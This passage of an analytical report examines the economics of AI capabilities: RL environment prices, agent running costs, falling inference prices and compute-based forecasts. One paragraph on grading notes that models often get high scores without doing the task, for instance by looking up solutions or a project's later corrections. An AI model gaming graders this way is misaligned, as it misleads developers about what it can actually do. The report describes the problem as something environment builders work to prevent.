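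By October, OpenAI was discussing access to Sora with a start-up that makes video tools for filmmakers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026). The start-up's founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research lead, Bill Peebles. The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reports that the start-up also planned to train its own video models.

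The case is therefore good evidence that a developer will withdraw a working capability when it expects to gain more by using the same chips for something else. Other companies kept investing in AI video, so the case is poor evidence that it cannot make money. A start-up with no coding business gives up much less by making videos than OpenAI does.

### Buying skill in a chosen field

Once a company has chosen a field, it can pay directly for training in that field, for example through reinforcement learning (RL) environments. An RL environment is a simulated workplace with graded tasks. It might be a copy of a spreadsheet program in which the model is asked to make a table of revenue by region. The model attempts each task many times, and a grader, usually a program, scores every attempt. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that it is more likely to use the methods from its better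 attempts.

This works only if some attempts score better than others, because the model learns nothing when they all fail or all succeed. For an article published by Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. Several wanted tasks that the model already completed at least 2–3% of the time. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, it has about a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. At 0.1%, the chance is about 6%. A developer therefore can't buy a skill far beyond its current model without first starting with easier tasks or building a better general model.

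The interviews also provide rare information about prices. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a very complex software task can cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000. One interviewee put a high-quality copy of a complex product, such as the workplace chat program Slack, at around $300,000. Two founders independently said that a buyer pays four to five times as much for exclusive use. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

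Developers also pay for the compute used to train on each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated that this would soon reach $2,400 per task. They assumed that each attempt would take 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, or $7.50. They also assumed that a training run would include 64 attempts at the task, for $480 of compute, and that a developer would reuse the task in five runs.

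The three founded Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, so they had an interest in concluding that developers should spend more on each one. Their estimate was also a forecast. Erdil and colleagues priced tokens at what customers pay because the developer could have sold the same chip time. That price is reasonable when customers are waiting for capacity, but too high when the chips would otherwise be idle. At Anthropic's ratio of serving costs to revenue, the compute would cost the developer about $360 per task.

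### The price of 10,000 tasks

These prices make it possible to estimate what a developer would pay to train a model in a new field. Suppose it buys 10,000 tasks, 50 simple website copies and five complex ones:

| Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tasks at $200 to $2,000 | $2 million | $20 million |
| 50 simple website copies at $20,000 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Five complex copies at $300,000 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
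| Compute at $2,400 per task | $24 million | $24 million |
| Total | $28.5 million | $46.5 million |

Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on research compute in 2026. The training set would cost 0.15–0.24% of that amount. If the quoted prices are for non-exclusive sales and the developer pays five times as much for exclusive rights, the high estimate rises to $136.5 million, which is still only 0.7% of the projected spending.

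The same purchase would be a major commitment for a smaller developer such as MiniMax, which spent $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025. The non-exclusive set would cost 20–33% of that amount.

Ten thousand tasks is a realistic number. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks to train its V3.2 model, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). The total cost of environments also matters, since Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in a year. But at these prices, a leading developer could afford to enter dozens of fields.

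Good tasks are harder to get than the money to pay for them. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that they could find experts fairly easily but struggled to manage them and check their work. One environment founder said this difficulty held back the company's revenue. A cheap, faulty task can also waste the much more expensive compute that a developer uses on it.

### Why coding and office work come first

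Mathematics and coding came first because a computer can check the answers. Coding is still in greatest demand, while some interviewees thought interest in mathematics was declining. Demand for office work, including expense reports, spreadsheets and customer records, is now growing quickly. One founder said developers look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and office work is often both.

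Customers' spending can also influence which capabilities AI companies fund. Much of Anthropic's recent growth came from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, as Hindustan Times reported, and nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with the company. A few buyers can have a lot of influence. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

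Coding also has an unusually large supply of free material for building tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that automatically turned 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub into 21,336 usable tasks. Programmers had already written tests for these changes, and the project uses those tests to grade answers. A task is valid only if at least one test fails before the original programmer's correction and all the failing tests pass after it. No comparable public archive exists for most kinds of legal advice or interior design, so a developer has to pay experts to invent the tasks and decide what counts as a good answer.

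Human grading would make training on this scale very expensive. With 10,000 tasks, 64 attempts at each and five training runs, people would have to grade 3.2 million attempts. At $10 per attempt, that would cost $32 million, more than the compute. If each attempt took a lawyer who charges $150 an hour half an hour to grade, the grading would cost $240 million.

Developers can reduce this cost by having another model grade the work against an expert's written criteria. But models often find ways to get a high score without doing the task, and interviewees said the most important quality of an environment is that it prevents this. In a coding task, the model may look up the solution or find the programmer's later corrections in the project's history. Testing a grader against such tricks takes many rounds. When good examples are easy to produce but hard to grade automatically, developers can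 instead train the model to imitate them.

Small markets pose a different problem, because the developer may take years to recover its money. Suppose the training set costs $46.5 million and each use of the new skill earns a margin of $10, so the developer breaks even after 4.65 million uses. Ten million programmers who each used the skill once a week would reach that number in less than a week. At the same rate, a profession of 20,000 people would take almost four and a half years, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. It could still use the tasks to train the newer models, but it could not reuse the compute it had spent on the original one.

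Small or hard-to-grade fields still get some money. Kourabi and Patel report that spending on photography, music and design has picked up. A field may also be cheap for a developer that already owns the software. Google, for example, does not need to build copies of Docs, Sheets and Maps. A software owner can also make a field harder for others to enter. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its shopping site, which makes it harder to turn skill at online shopping into a product.

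### Skills that nobody paid for separately

Companies' choices about which capabilities to pay for matter much less if general training produces most skills anyway. A language model learns from text about almost every subject, and no developer pays separately for its ability to explain a card game or summarise a medieval chronicle. Ho and colleagues' common scale for benchmarks also supports this view, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Some of the skills that models gain without separate funding are unwelcome, such as the hacking skill that comes with training in programming.

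Training in one field can also help in others. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI pools data from its separate programmes and feeds it back into an intermediate stage of training, and that this improves performance generally. They give no measurements, so it's unclear how much a field gains if it wasn't targeted. Because the pooled data comes from many fields, it's also hard to tell whether a field improved through transfer from other fields or through direct training.

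The interviews suggest that transfer between skills has limits. One environment founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but improve other abilities less than some other tasks do. A researcher at a smaller developer recommended choosing tasks that share skills, which would be unnecessary if every skill transferred equally well. These are opinions from people in the industry, and a better test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the tasks for a chosen field and one without, and compare them on work in other fields.

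Developers' spending is probably the strongest evidence that general training is not enough. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies to train its ChatGPT agent, which it would have had little reason to do if a general model could already operate those sites reliably. They also report that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for its flagship models over about 18 months, and that the improvements in that period came from further training alone.

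General training can take a model from never succeeding at a task to succeeding occasionally, which is enough for RL to begin. Paid training can then make the skill reliable enough to sell. A developer's choice of which fields to fund affects this second step more, so a list of funded fields predicts which skills will become dependable products better than it predicts everything a model will be able to do.

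## What a capability costs to use, and how fast that falls

After training, a model may be reliable enough to sell but still too expensive for most buyers. Extra customers share the cost of building the model, but each job adds its own running cost. If a job takes $80 of compute, a buyer who values it at $60 won't pay for it, however many others do.

A short chatbot answer costs very little to produce. Reasoning models cost more because they write out long working before they answer, and agents cost more because they read files, run programs and correct their mistakes over many steps. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case from late 2024, when OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

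Each token an agent uses can also cost more, because the model has to take account of everything it has read so far. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates what the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. They could write about 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but only about 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input, as in a long agent job. Each output token in the long job therefore takes about 40 times as much chip time. However, agents resend mostly the same text at each step, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes software that avoids much of the extra cost by storing the processed text for reuse.

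Total bills can rise quickly even when each job gets cheaper. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents modestly, but by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of tokens a day at list prices. By then, the research staff's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked.

### What an agent costs per hour of human work

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) pointed out that charts of growing time horizons leave out the cost of the work. If the tasks that agents can complete get three times longer each year and the cost of an attempt also triples, agents remain as competitive with people as before. If the cost of an attempt rises fivefold each year instead, an hour's worth of work gets two thirds more expensive every year.

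Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at the model's time horizon, divided by that horizon. The horizon is measured in the hours a skilled person would need, not the hours the model takes. He used a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with spending per task. He could not use METR's total spending, because METR runs its models until they stop improving and sometimes pays for far more computation than they needed. On the chart, the horizon at first grows faster than spending, so the hourly cost falls. It is lowest when the two grow at the same rate. After that the horizon grows more slowly than spending, and eventually extra money hardly helps.

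| Worker | Point on the chart | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | where extra spending stops helping | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | cheapest point | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks, its full horizon | $350 |
| Human software engineer | cheapest point | $120 |

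At $350 an hour, one attempt by o3 at a 1.5-hour task costs $525, compared with $180 for the engineer. The model fails at half of such tasks, so each success costs about $1,050 even if the customer can spot failures for free. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and expected practical use of agents to fall further behind the time-horizon trend.

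He acknowledged gaps in his data. The chart covers only a few models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend. METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from the prices of the older o1, so the figures for o3 and GPT-5 may be several times too high. Some models did not submit answers until their budget had almost run out, which makes it hard to tell when they stopped making progress.

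The method may also overstate costs because it divides a spending limit by a time horizon. Suppose a model needs a limit of $20 per task to reach a horizon of two hours, because the extra money lets it finish a few eight-hour tasks that raise its overall result. The method gives a cost of $10 an hour, even if the model completes two-hour tasks for $2, or $1 an hour.

METR (2026) has since proposed a more direct comparison with people, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is cheaper. In METR's experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, the horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the best agent achieved a speed-up of about 1.5% with a budget of $10,000. METR estimates that people need $2,500 for each 1% of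 speed-up, so they would have achieved the same result for about $3,750. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup wasted some of that money. The test also left out the stronger models released since. Even so, whether an agent is cheaper than a person depends on the budget, so no single hourly rate describes an agent's cost.

### More training or more inference

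Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) argues that spending more on RL, the kind of training behind reasoning models, is a poor way for developers to avoid high running costs. The main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing o1's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much RL compute.

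Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore adds about half as many points as a tenfold increase in inference. To match the gain from 100 times more inference, RL compute has to grow by the square of that, or 10,000 times. Calculating from the percentages gives a factor closer to 4,000, but Ord reads the RL slope as almost exactly half the inference slope. A later chart supports his reading: across o1 and o3, 10,000 times more RL compute raised the score on another version of AIME from about 26% to 88%.

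RL was still a good investment at first because developers had spent so little on it. If RL compute grows from 1% to 10% of the compute for initial training, the total rises by only 9%. By Ord's rule, that tenfold increase in RL helps about as much as tripling the number of tokens in every answer, which would triple the running cost. But once a developer spends as much on RL as on initial training, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025. He expected most later gains to come from longer reasoning, which customers pay for each time they use the model.

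In a reply for Epoch AI, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain agreed that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already do, and that much of the benefit of RL comes from teaching models to use longer outputs. But he thought the factor of 10,000 rested on too little data. OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and RL methods have probably improved since. In one published comparison, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though with much less compute than OpenAI used. Doubling the slope on OpenAI's chart would reduce the factor from 10,000 to 100.

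Progress at the frontier has not slowed since this exchange. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI score of 166 in September 2026, 16 points above GPT-5's score from August 2025. The gain doesn't settle the argument about costs, because a model can improve quickly while each task takes more compute.

### Why the same capability gets cheaper

Denain also objected that Ord had looked only at models that were the best available when they came out, which is when a capability is most expensive to use. Later models can often do the same work for much less, so the high running cost may be temporary.

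Denain's example is a score of about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach it. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Denain estimated that, in general, the cost of a capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. If an AI could first copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000, the same job two years later would cost $500 at the fast end of this range and $2,000 at the slow end.

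Distillation is one reason this cost falls. A developer has a large model, the teacher, write worked solutions to many tasks. It can then discard the wrong ones and train a smaller model to imitate the rest. Because the smaller model learns mostly from successful attempts, training it doesn't require paying again for all the failed ones through which the teacher learned the skill. A model that uses a tenth as many parameters per token also needs about a tenth of the compute per token, so each use costs less. Distillation appeals to developers with little compute, though they still need a teacher that already has the skill. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) discusses it as a way for Chinese and open-weight developers to compete with rivals that have ten times as much compute.

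Developers can also train models to reach an answer in fewer tokens. Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much shorter between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. According to The Decoder, Anthropic later said Opus 5 matched its predecessor's performance with 26% fewer steps on average.

Better serving software lets the same chips handle more work. To write each token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, about 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6. One reading can serve hundreds of users at once, which lowers the cost per user. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. Epoch AI estimates that this makes writing the output about three times as fast. The overall gain is 1.6 to 2 times, because the method does not speed up processing the input.

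New chips calculate faster and move data faster, and faster data movement matters more for long agent jobs. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### How fast prices have fallen

The most detailed price study found for this report is by Gundlach and colleagues, who combined benchmark results with token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated the cost of running each model on a whole test by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the token price at the time. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, counting only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

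Repeating the calculation for open-weight models alone helps separate the causes of the price decline. Anyone with the hardware can sell access to these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. The researchers divided the fall in open-weight prices by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the rest to better algorithms, which include distillation and better data. If prices fall faster across all models than across open-weight ones, the difference probably comes from shrinking profit margins.

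| Yearly fall in price for a given score | GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All causes multiplied | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The averages combine very different rates of price decline at different levels of performance. On the science test, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest group of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A recent capability may therefore get cheaper much faster than an old one that is already cheap.

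Other estimates vary because they measure the price of different things. Epoch AI had earlier found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, but it measured the price per token and ignored the growing number of tokens per answer. In September 2026, Roodman and Bye at Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI fell 13-fold over a year, slightly faster than Denain's range.

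List prices for each class of model fall much more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price per token halves every 1.10 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, which is a fall of 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. Flagship prices showed no clear decline. These results are compatible with the faster declines because developers keep replacing the models in each class with better ones. A customer who always buys the flagship pays a similar price per token for more capability, while one who needs only last year's capability can move to a cheaper class.

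Falling prices also don't refute Ord's concern about the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better result takes 100 times as much inference, the best result becomes ten times as expensive. On the science test, progress was only about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant.

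### Why benchmarks may exaggerate the fall

Small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in less familiar work, as Denain acknowledges. Suppose a large model costs $10 per job and succeeds 90% of the time, while a small one with the same benchmark score costs $1 but succeeds on only 45% of real jobs. If a person has to repair each failure for $20, both models cost an average of $12 per job including repairs, so the customer saves nothing even though the price of that benchmark score has fallen tenfold.

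The result also depends on which models are counted. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model in their data, the cost fell 3.8-fold a year on the science test and 7-fold a year on the mathematics test. They note that developers of the added models may have been aiming for speed or skills outside these tests. Customers who need those things may see smaller savings.

The evidence is weakest for agents, whose running costs matter most. Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 price points for their main estimate on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software. They estimate that prices fell 4.7-fold a year, but the 90% confidence interval runs from a rise of almost 50% to a 32-fold fall. Denain expects the decline to slow eventually, because a model below a certain size probably can't be a good general agent however well a developer distils it.

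### How long others have to wait

The price of a capability can start to fall only after someone has made it possible. METR (2026) defines the cost of a given score as the least spending at which a model reaches it, and a model that never reaches the score has no such cost, whatever the budget. Large investment in training and inference therefore largely decides who has a capability first. The later fall in price decides when others can afford it:

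delay in years = log(first price ÷ affordable price) ÷ log(yearly fall)

For a task that first costs $50,000, the delays are:

| Yearly fall in price | To $5,000 | To $500 | To $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 4.3 years | 8.7 years | 13.0 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 13-fold | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 31-fold | 0.7 years | 1.3 years | 2.0 years |

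If the cost falls fivefold a year, a drug company that would pay $20,000 for the task waits about seven months, and a small firm that would pay $500 waits almost three years. If it falls tenfold a year, the waits are about five months and two years, so a faster decline shrinks the advantage of a large budget. If a delay in the original investment means the first developer builds the capability a year later, everyone waits a year longer, including the small firm.

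Open-weight models give a rough idea of how quickly capabilities spread. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that within a year, frontier performance reaches models that can run on a consumer graphics card. Both lags are based on benchmark scores, so equally dependable work may take longer to arrive. An open-weight model can also match a closed model's score and still be expensive to run, because whoever runs it has to supply the chips.

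A shortage of chips could lengthen the wait. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. Suppose the price of a capability would normally fall fivefold a year, with cheaper hardware contributing a factor of 1.4. If the price of computing power instead rose by 30% a year, the capability's price would fall only about 2.7-fold a year, and the $50,000 task would take 4.6 years to reach $500 instead of 2.9. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users towards smaller ones, but it also expects those smaller models to match the current frontier soon.

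## Forecasting capabilities from projected spending

Developers raise money, order chips and sign leases well before their next models appear. A forecaster can use their plans to estimate how much compute future training runs will have, and from that, what the models might be able to do. The method has four steps:

1. Project the largest budget for a single training run in a future year.
2. Divide it by the expected price of compute to get the run's physical compute in FLOP.
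3. Multiply by the expected gain in algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute.
4. Use past results to translate effective compute into a capability.

Suppose the largest run in 2026 costs $1 billion and a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the run uses 10²⁷ FLOP. If budgets grow 3.5-fold a year, the largest run in 2028 will cost about $12 billion. If price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, that money will buy 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, effective compute in 2028 will be about 245 times its 2026 level. If the best model's ECI score rises nine points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, it would rise about 21.5 points in two years.

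Other published estimates for each step would change that result by very different amounts:

| Step | Alternative assumption | Change in the two-year forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Grows 2.4-fold a year | 3 points lower |
| Price of compute | Price-performance improves by 36% or 66% a year | Less than 1 point either way |
| Algorithms | Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 9 points higher |
| Capability | Tenfold compute adds 15 points | 14 points higher |

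The last step is the most uncertain, and the forecaster still has to work out what an index score means for a particular job. Genewein and colleagues also consider growth in compute fairly predictable but its effect on capabilities hard to predict. Exponential growth in compute produces only steady progress if each equal gain in capability takes ten times the effective compute, but it produces exponential progress if capability grows in proportion to effective compute. Part of this difference comes from the choice of measure, since the same recent models have improved steadily in ECI points and exponentially in time horizon.

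Before such indexes existed, forecasters often compared training compute with the human brain. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated the compute needed to simulate a brain for the first 18 years of life. Its middle estimate is about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but its highest is more than 300 billion times its lowest, a far larger gap than any plausible error in a budget forecast would produce.

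### Three forecasts of the largest training run

Past forecasts are hard to score because several sums could count as spending on AI. Developers rarely publish the cost of a single training run. If that cost grows by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 each year from Cottier and colleagues' $40 million estimate for GPT-4, it would reach $1–4 billion by late 2026. The lower end looks more likely, since all of Anthropic's final runs in the first half of 2026 probably cost a total of about $600 million.

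| Spending in 2026 | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| One frontier training run | $1–4 billion |
| OpenAI's planned compute bill for the year | $50 billion |
| Amazon's capital expenditure in the year to September | $211 billion |
| Capital expenditure on AI worldwide, yearly rate | Nearly $1 trillion |

Carey started from OpenAI's newly published finding that the compute used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The price of computing was falling much more slowly, so the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, at about $10 million. He set a ceiling for private companies of $20 billion per experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google at the time. Costs could rise 2,000-fold before reaching that ceiling, which would take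 about 3.5 to 4.5 years.

For the US government, he assumed a spending ceiling of 1% of national output, about $200 billion, similar to peak spending on the Manhattan Project. That ceiling allowed five to six years of growth. Specialised chips that made computing another thousand times cheaper could add three or four years, so his full range was 3.5 to 10 years.

The trend stopped almost at once. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the compute used in the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3, released in 2020, used just under twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. It cost perhaps $5–12 million, less than a thousandth of Carey's ceiling for private spending, so companies had not run out of money. They probably did not yet see a reason to spend more.

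Carey had presented his dates as upper limits, so an early stop does not contradict him. His $20 billion ceiling for one experiment also still holds in late 2026, but the research budgets he based it on have grown enormously. OpenAI's projected research compute for 2026 alone was around $19 billion, and Amazon's yearly capital expenditure has passed the amount he thought the US government could spend on one experiment. A ceiling based on current budgets becomes outdated when investors expect higher returns.

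Lohn and Musser (2022), in the CSET report *AI and Compute*, started from almost the same trend. They estimated costs from the price of renting Google's AI chips, which put the cost of training GPT-3 at $1.65 million or more. If the trend had continued, one training run would have cost $13.25 billion by May 2023, as much as the search for the Higgs boson. By October 2024 it would have cost more than a year of the Apollo programme, which at its peak share of national output would be about $450 billion today. In June 2026 the cost would have passed US national output. If the compute that a dollar buys had doubled every two years, this would have happened only 11 months later, in May 2027.

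They concluded that the trend had to break within two or three years, if it hadn't already, and it did. But compute still grew about fivefold a year, and the industry now spends more each year than the entire Apollo programme cost. They expected future progress to rely more on better algorithms and specialised applications, and advised governments to invest in researchers' skills rather than simply outspend rivals on compute. Algorithms did improve quickly, but the leading developers also kept increasing their spending.

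Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, tried to predict how much companies would be willing to spend as well as how much they could afford. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this figure would double every two years until it reached 1% of US output. This implies just under $2 billion for late 2026, well within the range in the table.

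Her forecast underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a task every two to three years, which is a four- to eightfold gain over six years. A threefold gain each year, now considered a low estimate, amounts to 729-fold over the same period. She also had to guess how much compute transformative AI would need, and her estimates, based on comparisons with biology, ranged from about 10²⁴ FLOP for a human childhood to 10⁴¹ for all of evolution. Her good spending forecast therefore did little to establish when transformative AI would arrive, and in 2022 she moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040.

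### How recent forecasts have done

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events), AI researchers, the public and Todd himself.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
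| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

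Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme, has been among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70–90% as fast as it described. It underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion.

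Todd attributes many of his own misses to the faster progress that began in 2024. He did not know whether it would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. He also misread low benchmark scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%.

The forecasts about money had much smaller errors than those about mathematics. That fits the pattern in Cotra's report, although most of these forecasters were not working from projected spending. Todd also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals to reach $225 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected no large effect on employment or national output by now.

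Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and models reached 72.6%. Forecasters were furthest off on Cybench, a hacking test, where models beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points.

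### Whether heavy investment makes progress smoother

Anyone who extends a trend assumes that capabilities will not suddenly jump. *Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, gives an economic reason to expect gradual progress. If an AI that does a job well would be very valuable, one that does it slightly less well is usually valuable too, and someone will build that one first. As more people and money go into finding such opportunities, fewer large ones remain. A sudden leap would mean that everyone had overlooked profitable steps along the way. Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

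Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed with Christiano in a written exchange in late 2021. He argued that investors can only pay for steps they know about, and that important advances often depend on ideas few people take seriously beforehand. He also thought steady inputs could have abrupt effects. In a pile of uranium, a chain reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes 0.99 others to split on average, but grows rapidly if it causes 1.01. Human brains evolved gradually from brains much like a chimpanzee's, yet only humans built rockets. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to keep AI's economic effects small until very late, so people might get little warning from the economy.

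The disagreement depends partly on whether an incomplete version of a capability is useful. Customers already pay for coding agents that fail at many tasks, so Christiano's argument fits them well. It is less clear whether it fits AI research. Agents that do only part of the research already speed it up, as he would expect, but Cunningham and colleagues' model also has a threshold like the one in the uranium. Investment could gradually push AI research to that threshold, after which progress could accelerate by itself.

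In their exchange, Christiano and Yudkowsky also estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, at 8% and at least 16% respectively. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, but a single event is weak evidence. FrontierMath scores fit Christiano's view better, because progress passed through many intermediate levels, although it was much faster than people expected. Scores rose from 2% in late 2024 to 24% with o3, about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

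Gradual progress can also be very fast. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (systems much better than humans at almost everything) within a year if developers do not slow down.

Christiano's argument also suggests that surprises should be expected in fields that have attracted little money, because nobody has taken the profitable early steps and a rich company can take several at once. If developers have spent only $1 million on a skill and one of them then spends $100 million, spending on that skill rises a hundredfold in a year, while the largest training budgets grow about 3.5-fold. A leading developer can easily afford this at the prices Barber and Denain reported.

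Forecasters can't use a trend line to predict when a buyer will decide to fund a neglected skill, because the earlier points reflect the lack of money. They should therefore look at how much a wealthy buyer could spend on a skill as well as how fast models have been improving at it. Some neglected fields will improve slowly even with more money, because experts disagree about good answers or the necessary data does not exist. A jump is most likely where the method already works elsewhere and only money is missing.

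### If spending stops growing

Many forecasts assume that spending will keep growing, though finance, power or chip supply could stop it. The time that compute takes to grow tenfold depends on its yearly growth:

years for a tenfold increase = log(10) ÷ log(yearly growth)

When compute grows fivefold a year, it takes about 1.4 years to increase tenfold. If spending stays constant and only price-performance improves, by 1.49 times a year, a tenfold increase takes about 5.8 years.

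The effect on capabilities depends on whether algorithms keep improving at the same rate:

| Case | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows fivefold and algorithmic efficiency threefold | 15 times | 0.9 |
| Spending is constant, algorithms improve as before | 4.5 times | 1.5 |
| Spending is constant, algorithms slow down in proportion | 2 times | 3.4 |

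Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, developed a model of the third case. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute and that researchers need growing amounts of compute for experiments to keep improving algorithms. After a short adjustment period, this gives

growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

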